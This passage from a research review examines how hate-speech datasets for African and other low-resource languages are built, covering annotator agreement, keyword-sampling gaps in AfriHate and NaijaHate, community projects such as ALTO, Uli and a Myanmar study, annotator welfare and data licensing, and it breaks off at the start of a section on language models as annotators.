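- They label new posts that depend on the same knowledge, mixed with new posts that don't. If they have learned what "Woyane" can mean, agreement should rise mostly on posts that use the word. A rise on every kind of post would fit a general habit of matching one another, although better knowledge of the guidelines could also cause it.
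- A qualified outsider reads the written reasons for a label, without names or vote counts. If the reasons alone change the outsider's mind, the group's change of mind probably didn't depend on rank or friendship.
- Two groups discuss the same posts separately. If both become unanimous but choose different labels, at least one group has converged on something other than the right answer.

Three annotators can't form two groups, but they can run the first two tests and may be able to find one outsider for a few dozen posts. They should also leave some randomly chosen posts undiscussed. Otherwise, improvement that comes from practice will look like a benefit of discussion.

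None of these tests can prove that a label is valid, since two groups can share a blind spot and an outsider may find a mistaken argument convincing. When a dispute depends on a checkable fact, such as whether the massacre at Axum took place, outside evidence is better than any amount of agreement.

Learning more does not always lead annotators to agree. An Eritrean annotator may come to understand why a Tigrayan colleague hears "Woyane" as an attack on a whole people, and still believe that a particular writer meant the party. If the procedure then forces them to choose one label, the agreement score will improve, but the project will lose the record of a real disagreement between two informed people.

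## Which harms, groups and dialects go unlabelled?

Annotators can only discuss what "Woyane" means if a post containing the word reaches them. Before a dataset records a post as harmful, a search has to find it, the annotators need enough time to reach it, they have to recognise the harm, and the guidelines need a category for that harm. A small pool of annotators can miss posts at every stage, and it misses some kinds more than others.

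Suppose people post 100 attacks on an ethnic group and 100 on disabled people. A keyword search finds 40 of the first and 5 of the second. Of these, annotators recognise 90% of the attacks on the ethnic group and half of those on disabled people. The dataset ends up with 36 labelled attacks on the ethnic group and two or three on disabled people, although the two kinds were equally common. The agreement score won't reveal the loss, because it covers only the posts that annotators read.

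### Searching with the words annotators know

Twitter's search tool could filter tweets by language for only two of AfriHate's languages, Amharic and Tigrinya. For the others, Muhammad and colleagues relied mainly on keywords, along with hashtags, locations and user accounts. The keyword lists varied widely in length, with 626 hateful or abusive keywords for Kinyarwanda, 185 for Hausa and 149 for isiZulu.

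The Hausa word *aboki* means a friend in northern Nigeria but is an insult in the south. Searching for it returns many harmless tweets, but a keyword list without it would miss the southern insults. Northerners may not think to include it, so three annotators from one northern city could easily leave it out. To widen the lists, Muhammad and colleagues asked social media influencers to have their followers submit hateful words anonymously, which brought in vocabulary from people of many backgrounds.

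Even a good keyword list can miss nearly all hateful posts. In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) studied Nigerian Twitter, where most tweets are in English. They compiled 89 hate-related keywords from lexicons and dictionaries, and 45 names for groups often targeted. Annotators then read 30,000 randomly chosen tweets and found 49 hateful ones. About 94% of those 49 contained none of the keywords, so a keyword search would have found about three of them. Among hateful tweets collected using the keywords, only 7.5% contained none. Anyone who saw only that second sample would wrongly conclude that Nigerian hate speech nearly always uses the listed words.

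### What AfriHate's zeros mean

AfriHate's annotators also recorded whom each hateful tweet targeted, and could choose more than one target.

| Language | Ethnicity | Politics | Religion | Gender | Disability | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algerian Arabic | 269 | 118 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Amharic | 902 | 1,247 | 130 | 15 | 0 | 199 |
| Hausa | 32 | 0 | 38 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Igbo | 383 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
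| isiXhosa | 94 | 0 | 0 | 111 | 3 | 0 |
| isiZulu | 241 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Kinyarwanda | 94 | 1,096 | 10 | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 150 | 63 | 207 | 6 | 26 | 0 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 537 | 87 | 105 | 50 | 1 | 15 |
| Oromo | 462 | 1,550 | 31 | 12 | 0 | 767 |
| Somali | 74 | 703 | 19 | 17 | 0 | 208 |
| Swahili (Kiswahili) | 2,799 | 233 | 336 | 117 | 112 | 501 |
| Tigrinya | 573 | 2,251 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 85 |
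| Twi | 245 | 32 | 14 | 12 | 32 | 14 |
| Yorùbá | 103 | 33 | 22 | 13 | 2 | 76 |

Ethnicity and politics account for 81% of the target labels, gender for 2% and disability for 1%. Eight of the 15 languages have no examples labelled as hate aimed at disabled people, and Tigrinya and isiZulu have none labelled as hate based on gender.

These zeros probably don't reflect what people post. IsiXhosa and isiZulu are closely related languages spoken in the same country, and each had three annotators and a pre-selection step, but isiXhosa has 111 gender labels and isiZulu has none. Different keywords or annotators could easily produce that gap. Hausa, isiXhosa and isiZulu also have no political hate labels, although people argue about politics in all three.

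AfriHate records no gender-based hate among its 2,940 hateful Tigrinya tweets, but sexism evidently does appear on Tigrinya social media. For *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (Gaim, Song and colleagues, 2025), nine native speakers labelled 13,717 YouTube comments by topic as well as abusiveness, and they gave 663 of them the topic "sexist". Not all of these are necessarily hateful, and YouTube users may write differently from Twitter users.

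Some zeros may also come from gaps in the records. Hausa has 343 hateful tweets but only 72 target labels, so many of these tweets seem to have no target recorded. IsiZulu has 147 hateful tweets but 241 ethnicity labels, which suggests the two tables count different things, perhaps final labels in one and individual annotators' choices in the other. Tigrinya has 2,925 target labels for its 2,940 hateful tweets, so missing records are less likely to explain its zeros.

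Datasets can neglect some groups even in languages with many annotators. According to *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), researchers have studied hate against disabled people relatively little. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports that in HateXplain, a widely used English dataset, the three most frequent target groups make up 44.4% of labelled items and the ten rarest only 2.7%. Researchers working on English can fill such a gap with a separate dataset on the neglected group, but in isiZulu the same three people might have to build both datasets.

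### Harms without a reader or a category

If a search finds a harmful post but none of the annotators recognises the harm, they label it neutral. Training a classifier on that label is worse than leaving the post out, because it teaches the classifier to treat the post as harmless. AfriHate's pre-selection step can also remove the post before the other annotators see it. If the person who pre-selects tweets recognises only 30% of coded insults, at most 30% can get through that step, however much the other annotators know.

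Some projects exclude a harm on purpose. Gaim and colleagues, for example, labelled only overt abuse and left subtle prejudice for later work. This probably makes the labels more consistent, but a classifier trained on them has little chance to learn to recognise prejudice expressed politely.

The list of categories also affects which groups go unlabelled. AfriHate has no target category for sexual orientation, so annotators who saw hate against gay people had to choose "gender" or "other". Six languages have no "other" labels, while Oromo has 767, which could refer to almost anyone. In the Nigerian study, Tonneau and colleagues noticed hate against South Africans, British people and men, none of whom were on their list of target groups. Annotators for *HateDay* could type the name of the targeted group, so they could record groups that nobody had anticipated, but the published breakdown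 combined rare targets such as disability, caste and age under "other".

A dataset may not cover every group that its definition names. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) describes a review of 492 hate-speech datasets, which found mismatches between the groups in a dataset's definition, the groups in its labels and the groups that classifiers detect.

Having the right category doesn't guarantee examples either. In *ALTO*, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) labelled online gender-based violence in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili, using posts from keyword searches and community tiplines. Their categories included doxxing (publishing someone's private details or threatening to). They found 87 cases of doxxing in about 1,000 Swahili items and none in similar numbers of Arabic and French items. They warn that the data isn't representative, so these zeros, like AfriHate's, are weak evidence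 of absence.

### Scripts, dialects and mixed languages

Tigrinya is written in the Ge'ez script, but many people type it in Latin letters with improvised spellings. Gaim and colleagues collected 4.1 million comments from popular YouTube channels and found that around 64% of the Tigrinya comments contained romanized text. AfriHate lists only the Ge'ez script (under the name Ethiopic) for its Tigrinya tweets. A keyword list in Ge'ez can't match a romanized insult, and a list in Latin letters would need many spellings of each word.

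Gaim and colleagues deliberately included both Ge'ez and romanized comments, but only 30% of their labelled comments are romanized or mixed. This matters if a classifier handles one script better than the other. For example, a classifier that is right on 86% of Ge'ez comments and 70% of the others would score 81% on a test set with the labelled data's mix of scripts, but 76% on comments with the original mix.

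In their audit of safety datasets, Onuoha and colleagues found no Hausa data in Ajami, an Arabic-based script used to write the language. The African-language sets covered mixed-language text better than the French sets did, with three Swahili sets and one Hausa set explicitly including text mixed with English. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), most safety evaluations contain no mixed-language text.

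Widely spoken languages have similar gaps between dialects. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 140 datasets for their three languages and found four that suited their purpose. All four contained Arabic in mixed dialects, and the three that contained French didn't specify a variety. The researchers cite earlier work showing that Arabic detection favours Modern Standard, Gulf and Egyptian Arabic and performs worse on Levantine. A project can therefore have plenty of Arabic or French annotators and still have nobody who knows the insults used in Amman or Abidjan.

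### Why random samples miss rare harms

A random sample avoids the bias of a keyword list but requires far more reading. For *HateDay*, 36 annotators labelled 240,000 random tweets, with three annotators for each of eight languages and each of four countries. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, compared with 0.29% in the later Twitter audit. The rate was higher presumably in part because *HateDay* also counted attacks on political groups.

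The Kenyan sample of 20,000 tweets contained only 31 hateful ones, and none of them was religious hate. If religious hate made up 5% of all hateful tweets in Kenya, a sample of 31 would still contain none about 20% of the time (0.95³¹). If it made up 9%, this would happen about 5% of the time. So although the sample is good evidence that hate was rare on Kenyan Twitter that day, it is weak evidence about which groups the hate targeted.

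A small pool of annotators cannot find enough examples of rarer harms. If 1% of hateful Kenyan tweets targeted disabled people, annotators would need to read about 1.9 million random tweets to find 30 examples. Three annotators who each read every tweet, at 1,000 a day per person, would need about eight years.

Projects therefore search for harmful posts. Gaim and colleagues started with a small set of words and expanded it to 8,728 by using a language model trained on their comments to find words that appeared in similar contexts. They chose 15,000 comments containing these words and added 5,000 random ones as a control group. Annotators marked 65.2% of the labelled comments chosen with the list as abusive, compared with 14.3% of the random ones. Searching with the expanded list also turned up more varied vocabulary than searching with existing lists of toxic words.

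Targeted sampling makes harm look more common than it is and classifiers look more precise than they are. For example, a classifier that finds 80% of abusive posts and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will have higher precision on a targeted sample than on ordinary posts, because a larger share of the targeted sample is abusive.

| Where the posts come from | Share that is harmful | Flagged posts that are harmful |
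|---|---|---|
| Targeted Tigrinya comments | 65.2% | 94% |
| Random Tigrinya comments | 14.3% | 57% |
| Random Nigerian tweets | 0.16% | 1.3% |

The classifier performs equally well in all three rows, but its warnings are nearly useless in the last one because harmless posts outnumber hateful ones by more than 600 to one.

Targeted sampling also distorts the mix of victims, since a list with 50 ethnic slurs and two insults for disabled people will return mostly ethnic hate. *HateDay* found that political hate made up a larger share of hate than it does in academic datasets in two-thirds of the languages and countries, while religious hate made up a smaller share. Classifiers did better where the groups covered by academic datasets more closely matched the groups actually targeted (a correlation of 0.76), but their performance had no significant correlation with the amount of labelled data.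 Twelve languages and countries are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that a few hundred posts about a missing group may help more than another 10,000 found with the same keywords.

The classifiers' average precision, which summarises precision at every level of recall, was 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on *HateDay*. Some of this drop comes from the rarity of hateful posts in *HateDay* rather than from poor coverage. A classifier that ranked posts at random would score roughly the share of hateful posts, which is about 31% in English academic datasets but under 1% in *HateDay*.

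Active learning is a compromise between the two kinds of sampling. In the Nigerian study, a classifier repeatedly picked out tweets it rated as likely to be hateful, annotators labelled 100 of them each time, and the researchers retrained it. About a quarter of the tweets chosen this way were hateful, and 72.5% of the hateful ones contained none of the original keywords. Training on this more varied set improved the detection of hate in random tweets. Muhammad and colleagues, however, consider the method unsuitable for under-resourced African languages. One risk is that the first classifier learns from keyword-based posts, so it may keep missing kinds of hate absent from those posts.

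### What the audit of Hausa, Swahili and French found

Onuoha and colleagues examined what is left for a whole language after these losses. They studied 25 language slices, each the part of a dataset in one language, with seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. For each slice they filled in 31 fields, including the text's source, who labelled it and whether others could obtain it. They checked these details against the dataset's paper, its online repository and, where possible, the released files.

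They also mapped each dataset's labels to six kinds of harm. They counted coverage as native only if people had written or collected the text in that language instead of translating it.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | native | native | native |
| Harassment | native | native | native |
| Self-harm | none | adapted translation | native |
| Sexual content | translated | adapted translation | native |
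| Extremism | none | native (partial) | translated |
| Misinformation | translated or synthetic | native | translated |

Neither African language has native data on self-harm or sexual content, and Hausa has no self-harm data of any kind. People often use euphemisms for both subjects. Sentences translated from English can test whether a system recognises a plain statement about suicide, but they won't contain the indirect phrases a Hausa teenager might use.

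Onuoha and colleagues conclude that coverage depends partly on what each language's research community has chosen to study. Of the six kinds of gap they assessed, only two clearly follow the order that scarcity alone would predict, with French best, Swahili second and Hausa last. These two are whether the text is native and whether others can obtain it. One Hausa dataset, for example, was advertised as having 17,150 labelled tweets, which its creators never released. But Swahili and French each have native coverage of four harms. Swahili has native misinformation data because local researchers responded to an election, while French has none. One French collection of 25,000 web prompts has no human harm labels.

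Agreement didn't follow the expected order either, as the six slices with a published score for their own language show:

| Slice | Agreement score |
|---|---|
| Hausa, AfriHate | 0.75 |
| Hausa, AfriSenti | 0.66 |
| Swahili, AfriHate | 0.55 |
| Swahili, political hate speech (last round) | 0.55 |
| Swahili, XtremeSpeech | 0.13 |
| French, PolyGuard | about 0.47 |

The agreement scores are lower for Swahili than for Hausa, although Swahili has more resources. This is a fair objection to the scarcity account, but it rests on little evidence. AfriSenti's scores are for agreement on whether a tweet is positive or negative, so AfriHate is the only Hausa harm dataset with a score. Within AfriHate, only the Hausa tweets were pre-selected, which may have made them easier to agree on.

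Some of Swahili's ten slices also share the same source material. AfriHate's Swahili tweets come from AfriSenti, an election-misinformation dataset called PolitiKweli, and a set of Kenyan hate speech. The political hate-speech dataset by Onyango and colleagues merges the same three collections. So four of the audited datasets draw on one pool of tweets under different labels. If the original searches missed hate against disabled people, relabelling the tweets won't add it. A developer who trains a classifier on one of these datasets and tests it on another may be testing it on tweets from its training data. Onuoha and colleagues also note that offensive content was deleted from a sentiment dataset, evidently AfriSenti, during collection, which makes it a poor source for a hate-speech dataset.

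Only one person assessed each slice in the audit, and Onuoha and colleagues didn't measure how consistent these judgments were. They also acknowledge that their search was probably incomplete. It left out *HausaHate*, which appears in *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of resources for Nigerian languages. It also left out *A multilingual dataset for offensive language and hate speech detection*, which includes Hausa, and *Dataset Creation and Baseline Models for Sexism Detection in Hausa* (2025). All three concern hate, offensive language or sexism, which Hausa data already covers, so including them wouldn't fill the gap in self-harm data.

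## What do community-run labelling projects gain, and what do they cost?

Gaps like the missing Hausa data on self-harm are easier to notice when people who face the harm help build the dataset. Activists, journalists and local organisations have helped build datasets in several projects, mostly on abuse against women. They know insults and threats that outsiders miss. But these projects often recruit through one network, and there is little evidence on whether their labels are better than those of hired annotators.

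### Four kinds of control

Community members may supply only labels, or they may also supply examples, write the categories, and decide who can use the data and for what. Those who supply only labels have the least power, because other people have already decided which posts to read and what counts as harm.

The ALTO dataset by Zhang and colleagues came from Meedan, a technology non-profit, and partner organisations in Jordan, Kenya and Nigeria. For *The Uli Dataset*, Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues (2023) worked with activists to label gendered abuse in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*, by Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues, describes work with eight people in Myanmar before the 2020 election. For *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) held workshops where activists and journalists labelled news reports about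 gender-related killings.

| Project | Who labelled | Where examples came from | Who wrote the categories | What happened to the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTO | Two women and an expert per language | Public reports, and searches with partners' keywords | Partners and researchers, who revised them after annotators disagreed | Public release with conditions |
| Uli | 16 activists and researchers | Searches with activists' slurs, and lists of accounts | Researchers, after interviewing activists | Public release under an open licence |
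| Myanmar | Eight politically informed residents | Searches with keywords they had checked | Researchers, from UN and Facebook definitions | Facebook's terms barred sharing |
| News reports | 28 workshop participants | News alerts, and articles participants sent in | Researchers, with participants' additions | Participants discussed future uses |

Communities had some say over categories in all four projects, but none of them appears to have had formal control of the finished data.

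### How ALTO collected and labelled posts

A tipline is a messaging account to which people can forward abusive posts. ALTO's partners ran tiplines on WhatsApp, Telegram and Facebook Messenger. Tiplines can collect insults that are not on any keyword list, but take-up varied by region, so the team added posts from keyword searches on X. This produced 19,136 items. The team used a classifier to help choose 3,022 of them for labelling: 954 in Levantine Arabic, 1,026 in African French and 1,042 in Swahili.

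Zhang and colleagues don't report how many items came from the tiplines, so we can't tell whether the tiplines turned up abuse that the keywords missed. They also left out reports from image and video platforms such as Instagram and TikTok. This may be a large omission, since the activists whom Arora and colleagues consulted said much of the abuse was in images and videos.

Annotators first recorded whether a post, harmful or not, was about women, girls or other vulnerable gender or sexual identities. They then chose a broad type of harm, such as threats, and a specific one, such as threats of sexual violence. After each of the first two batches, they met the researchers to discuss disagreements. One disagreement was about posts that insulted men with slurs for women. The group decided that these posts were gendered but were not gender-based violence unless the slurs were so extreme that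 they would distress women reading them. Annotators then relabelled the earlier posts under the new rules.

The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each question.

| Language | Is it gendered? | Broad type of harm | Specific type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levantine Arabic | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| African French | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Swahili | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

The lowest score is for whether an Arabic post concerned gender at all, which looks like the easiest question. Each score also comes from only two annotators at a time. The experts were supposed to settle disagreements, but the classifier experiments used only the 2,117 items with full agreement, an expert decision or a minor disagreement. The other 30% apparently remained unresolved.

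### What training on ALTO changed

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models by training them further on ALTO's labels. For each language, the table compares a model fine-tuned for that language with the best existing model, which was always one of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models.

| Language | F1 | Harmful posts found | Harmless gendered posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
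| Levantine Arabic | 0.73 → 0.82 | 62% → 80% | 12% → 23% |
| African French | 0.68 → 0.74 | 73% → 79% | 59% → 45% |
| Swahili | 0.52 → 0.68 | 39% → 78% | 19% → 66% |

In Swahili, the fine-tuned model found about 188 of the 241 harmful posts, up from 94, but its false alarms rose from about 30 to 125. It flagged two-thirds of the harmless posts that mentioned women or gender. A platform that deleted whatever this model flagged would remove many ordinary posts by and about the women it was trying to protect. A single model trained on all three languages found more of the harmful posts, but it flagged 59% of harmless gendered posts in Arabic, 79% in French and 75% in Swahili. One French false alarm was a complaint that a man had taken the writer for a "go facile", slang for a promiscuous girl.

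Swahili still had the lowest F1 after fine-tuning. The Swahili model missed 45% of posts that objectified women and six of the 13 that revealed or threatened to reveal private details. The researchers think the main obstacle is that the underlying models were trained on so little Swahili text. Noisy labels may also have contributed, since annotators agreed least on the broad type of harm in Swahili.

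These gains can't be credited to community involvement alone. The fine-tuned models also learned from older datasets, and the published results don't include a model trained only on those. The team also didn't ask hired annotators to label the same posts for comparison. As with the Sudanese classifier, the same people supplied both the training and test labels. The older datasets provide a more independent test, but their Swahili test set had only three harmful posts.

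Slightly more direct evidence comes from English. Arora and colleagues cite Waseem (2016), who found that classifiers trained on feminist activists' labels did better than those trained on amateurs' labels.

### How activists changed the questions in Uli

Uli is a browser tool that hides abusive posts from the person who installs it. Before labelling began, Arora and colleagues consulted more than 30 activists and researchers in South Asia. Participants were willing to let the tool hide too much, and they wanted it to catch abuse that platform rules allowed. That preference is sensible for one's own screen, but a platform that used the same labels to delete posts for everyone would apply a standard that participants had chosen for a different purpose.

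Four researchers of marginalised genders spent three months reducing a long list of categories to two questions: whether a post was gendered abuse and whether it was explicit or aggressive. Pairs of activists then labelled 100 posts, discussed their disagreements and repeated the exercise two or three times. Because the team had removed usernames, the activists had to guess whom a reply addressed, and their guesses affected their labels. The team therefore split the first question into two: whether the post was gendered abuse when directed at a person of marginalised gender, and whether it was gendered abuse when not directed at such a person.

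Some annotators still seem to have found the questions confusing. A post that is gendered abuse whoever receives it should also be abuse when a woman receives it, yet one Hindi annotator answered yes to the first and no to the second 412 times. The wording may be partly responsible, because the paper swaps its explanations of the two questions from one passage to the next.

The project began with 20 annotators and ended with six for Hindi and five each for Tamil and English. Agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.26, for abuse directed at a marginalised person in English, to 0.72, for explicit language in Tamil. Only about a fifth of the roughly 7,600 to 7,900 posts per language had more than one annotator, so most labels reflect one person's reading. One English annotator marked 304 posts as gendered abuse under at least one question, and only one of those labels depended on the target being a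 marginalised person. For another annotator, 547 of 962 did. Arora and colleagues warn against comparing annotators because they labelled different numbers of posts, but that alone wouldn't explain such different proportions.

The better of two fine-tuned models had F1 scores from 0.70 to 0.90, averaged over abusive and other posts. The labels with its lowest and highest scores also had the lowest and highest agreement. Unlike the ALTO team, the researchers didn't report how existing models performed without fine-tuning, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

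### Why agreement rose in Myanmar

The Myanmar project recruited through public Facebook pages about politics and social issues. Its project manager interviewed the first 12 people to respond and chose eight, five women and three men. Each person labelled 100 posts a day for four days and discussed disagreements with a partner and a facilitator. Average agreement between partners rose from 68.75% to 93%.

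Over the same four rounds, however, the share of posts marked hateful fell from 36% to 5%. This raised chance agreement, calculated from each annotator's totals, from about 59% to 90%, and a kappa based on these averages would have risen only from about 0.24 to 0.31.

The annotators' standards must have changed, because the researchers had shuffled the posts and the first batch is unlikely to have contained nearly seven times as much hate as the last. One person marked 76 of the first 100 posts hateful and only four of the next 100. The guidelines required an attack on a protected characteristic such as religion, so calling the military corrupt did not count. The discussions may have taught people this rule, or made them too reluctant to mark anything hateful. They may also have replaced a broader local idea of harm with the definition the researchers had adapted from the UN and Facebook.

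After the four rounds, one person labelled each remaining post. The final dataset had 5,646 posts, of which 225 were hateful. The best classifier reached an F1 of 0.69 without oversampling and 0.92 when Nkemelu and colleagues used it to balance the data. Oversampling usually means repeating the rare hateful examples, and they don't say whether they set aside the test posts before doing it. If they didn't, copies of the same post could have appeared in both training and testing, making 0.92 too high.

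### What local people noticed

The best argument for community projects comes from individual posts whose harm is easy to miss without local knowledge. Meedan's *Detecting tech-facilitated gender-based violence in Swahili, Levantine Arabic, and African French* gives the example of "asalimiwe", Swahili for "let them be greeted". A translator would see a greeting, but during Kenya's 2024 protests it became a call to publish someone's phone number or address so that others could harass them. Another Kenyan post compared a woman to a truck with a number plate from the 1960s, implying that she was too old to marry. In Jordan, people used a proverb about the last plucked hen in the henhouse to belittle a human rights lawyer.

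Local knowledge can also prevent false alarms. In Myanmar, three of the context experts removed 56 of 128 keywords from an online list because those words would have brought in too many harmless posts.

Community participation can also improve the categories. Gao and colleagues first wrote their categories in English, with "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language. Spanish speakers read the translation as "crimen pasional", a phrase that has been used to excuse men who kill women. Participants also added a category for grammar that hides the killer's responsibility. One group found six problems that the facilitators had missed in an article already labelled for demonstration. When participants disagreed about what was normal in a newsroom, they could ask the journalist in the group.

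A hired annotator who follows Kenyan politics might also know "asalimiwe". A project could measure the community annotators' advantage by giving the same posts to paid native speakers with no ties to the partner organisation and counting the coded attacks each group recognised. None of the four projects reports doing this.

### Recruitment through one organisation's network

ALTO's main annotators were similar enough to risk making the same errors. All were members of the partner organisations or consultants to them. The four Kenyan women were aged 25 to 35 and had degrees, although Meedan notes that Sheng varies with age, class and region. For African French, which the researchers say 228 million people use, the listed annotators were one woman from Benin and one from Nigeria.

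Arora and colleagues included Dalit, Muslim and trans annotators to widen their pool, but most came from large Indian cities. The open call in Myanmar could reach beyond one organisation's contacts, though choosing from the first 12 replies favoured people who were often online. Gao and colleagues wrote to their existing activist network and invited journalists' groups. These remedies are sensible, but nobody measured whether they changed the labels.

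### Advocates judging abuse against their own cause

People who campaign against online abuse may apply more harm labels than others would, either because they recognise abuse better or because they are too ready to see it. Shared politics can also make agreement easier. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their participants' common feminist commitments reduced friction.

The direct evidence is weak. *Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence* describes a pilot study that surveyed crowd workers' attitudes and found no correlation with how they labelled sexism. This is mildly reassuring, but a pilot could easily miss a modest effect, and a result from crowd workers may not apply to campaigners.

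ALTO used experts to settle disputes, but these experts were also researchers on the study, so they were not outside judges. Uli published each annotator's labels so others can look for unusual patterns. In Myanmar, local legal experts reviewed the guidelines and asked for a complete list of protected characteristics. None of the projects measured whether its remedy reduced bias.

A useful check would be to mix in posts that use similar slurs and a similar tone against opponents of the cause. If annotators excuse those posts without a reason in the guidelines, they are probably judging the target as well as the abuse.

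### A few people reading much of the abuse

Community annotators may already be worn down by the abuse they are asked to read. *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection* (Arora and Prabhakar, 2024) reports that fatigue was the most prominent reaction to hate speech in the discussions that led to Uli. Some people working on ALTO had suffered abuse similar to that in the posts.

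*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) advises projects to spread distressing work across a team. ALTO could hardly do that with only two annotators per language, so it instead trained them beforehand to recognise trauma and reduce harm while labelling. Gao and colleagues offered group chats and weekly calls, and participants said the conversations were valuable. *HarmPot* (2024), on a dataset of posts that could lead to offline harm, describes a limit of 200 texts a week, counselling, and compulsory weekly meetings for venting.

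*NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024), a survey of research on replies to hate speech, goes further and calls simple precautions "enough" to protect annotators' mental health. These include regular breaks, meetings and no more than three hours of labelling a day. At the 30 to 40 seconds per item that commercial moderators get, an annotator would label 270 to 360 texts in three hours, more than *HarmPot* allowed in a week. Such different limits suggest that nobody knows how much labelling is safe. None of these projects reports measuring whether its precautions worked.

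In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a way to reduce the emotional strain of reading hate speech. They asked 80 people to moderate 100 comments from a Korean hate-speech dataset. Some saw versions that hid the target or softened the insults, and one group could click to see the original words. Participants who saw the altered versions said in interviews that the softened text protected them, but their fatigue and negative emotions were no lower than in the group that saw the original comments.

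Accuracy stayed between 0.75 and 0.80 in all groups, but people who saw altered comments rated the hate as less severe, which would be a problem for a project that labels severity. The experiment was also too short to show what happens over months of work. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat annotators' appreciation of a welfare measure as proof that the measure protects them.

### Unpaid work and uneven pay

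Activists often give their time because they care about the cause, which makes it easy for researchers to underpay them. ALTO's team paid the partner organisations, including for annotation, but didn't publish the rates. Uli's team paid annotators per post and let them leave whenever they wished. The Myanmar team paid its annotators and supplied laptops and internet connections.

Gao and colleagues give the fullest account of payment. They didn't pay the 50 people at their first workshop, partly because 113 had registered and their universities could not easily handle so many payments. Later participants received $60 for a preparatory meeting and a two-hour workshop, or $100 if they led a group. For labelling at home, everyone received $40, plus $50 to $150 for doing more articles. Someone who labelled one article earned $40, while someone who labelled 60 could earn at most $190, or about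 $3 per article. The base payment compensates people for doing even a little of this work, which can be hard, but it doesn't settle how much to pay those who do a lot.

Some payments arrived late, and researchers had to advance funds. Participants' feedback was mostly positive, though the researchers acknowledge that unhappy participants may have kept quiet. About 45 people attended the later workshops, and 28 went on to label articles. Nobody tested whether different pay would have kept more of them involved or improved the labels.

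### Credit and the risk of identification

Naming annotators gives them credit but can expose them to the people whose posts they labelled. Uli listed every annotator as a co-author except one who asked to remain anonymous, and published individual labels under codes instead of names. Because each language had only five or six annotators, someone who knows the group might still guess who assigned which labels.

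The risk to annotators can increase after a project ends. The Myanmar annotators lived in the country, where the military seized power in February 2021, a few months after the election for which the annotators had labelled posts. Nkemelu and colleagues don't name the eight annotators, but do thank a local foundation for serving as context experts.

ALTO's researchers removed usernames and web links to protect people mentioned in the posts, and withheld everything labelled as doxxing. These protections are reasonable, but other developers can't train on the withheld posts. Redaction can also fail, as in the team's published instructions for testing one model, which still include a politician's name with a phone number. None of the projects reports testing whether an outsider could identify its annotators or the people in its posts.

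### Who may use the data afterwards

Uli's open licence lets anyone reuse the labels if they give credit, including companies that contributed nothing. ALTO also uses an open licence, but users must first agree to its intended purpose, and the researchers forbid using it to train harmful generative models. In Myanmar, Facebook's terms determined how the labels could be reused before the annotators had any say.

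*Swivuriso* (2025), a paper on a South African speech dataset, describes how some African projects have tried to give language communities more control. One model is the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, which *Mafoko* (2025) applies to South African terminology lists. According to *Mafoko*, the license gives African researchers access with few barriers, ensures contributors receive credit, and requires later users to return some value to the people who supplied the data.

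*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar licence and tries it on isiXhosa speech recordings. Research use is free, as is commercial use by African organisations, but other companies pay a fee. The fees must fund more data in the same language through a local partner. The researchers project that this could expand a dataset from 10 hours of speech to 893 in a year, but their assumptions don't seem to support that. They assume monthly fees that start at 1% of the dataset's original cost and grow by 20% a quarter, which totals about 16% of that cost over the year. At the original cost per hour, this would pay for fewer than two more hours.

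These licences also do not settle who speaks for a community. IsiXhosa has about 19 million speakers, so some organisation has to act for them. A women's group and a religious council, for example, might disagree about who should use a dataset of sexist posts.

Charging a fee also can't prevent buyers from using harm labels to generate abuse or find posts by dissidents. Screening users addresses these risks more directly. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) describes a system that follows agreements with contributing communities and bases access on the purpose of the request, the applicant's institution and a commitment to ethical use. Screening could keep some abusers out, but it could also exclude a capable Hausa-speaking researcher who has no university post.

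## Can language models, translation or outside annotators fill the gap?

A project that can't find or keep enough annotators can use a language model to label the posts, translate them for people who read a more widely spoken language, or hire fluent speakers who live abroad or speak another dialect. All three options produce labels quickly, but each leaves out some of the knowledge that makes local annotators hard to replace.

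An LLM judge normally gets only the text, the guidelines and perhaps a few examples, not the rest of the conversation. Its training data may also predate a new code word. It makes some of the same errors as the people it replaces. If the guidelines leave out caste, the model will probably miss caste insults, just as careful annotators do. A slur that most speakers don't recognise is also likely to be rare in the model's training data.

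### Seventeen models labelling Bangla hate speech

For *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) assembled 5,000 comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, split evenly among gender, religion, entertainment, politics and geopolitics. Three graduate students labeled each comment by majority vote as one of five kinds of harm or as "not hateful", the label given to half the comments. Seventeen language models then labeled the same comments.

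To test for bias, they assigned each model an annotator identity, such as a woman, a Muslim or a politician, and then repeated the task with the opposite identity, such as "not female". The comment stayed the same, so a changed label came from the assigned identity or from random variation between runs. The 21 identities also describe people mentioned in the comments, but the test changed only the supposed annotator, so it can't show whether a model is stricter about insults to women than about insults to men.

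The table gives the share of labels that changed for three identities, and each model's agreement with the students under the identity "female".

| Model | Female or not | Politician or not | Journalist or not | Cohen's kappa with the students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.7% | 30.9% | 31.5% | 0.24 |
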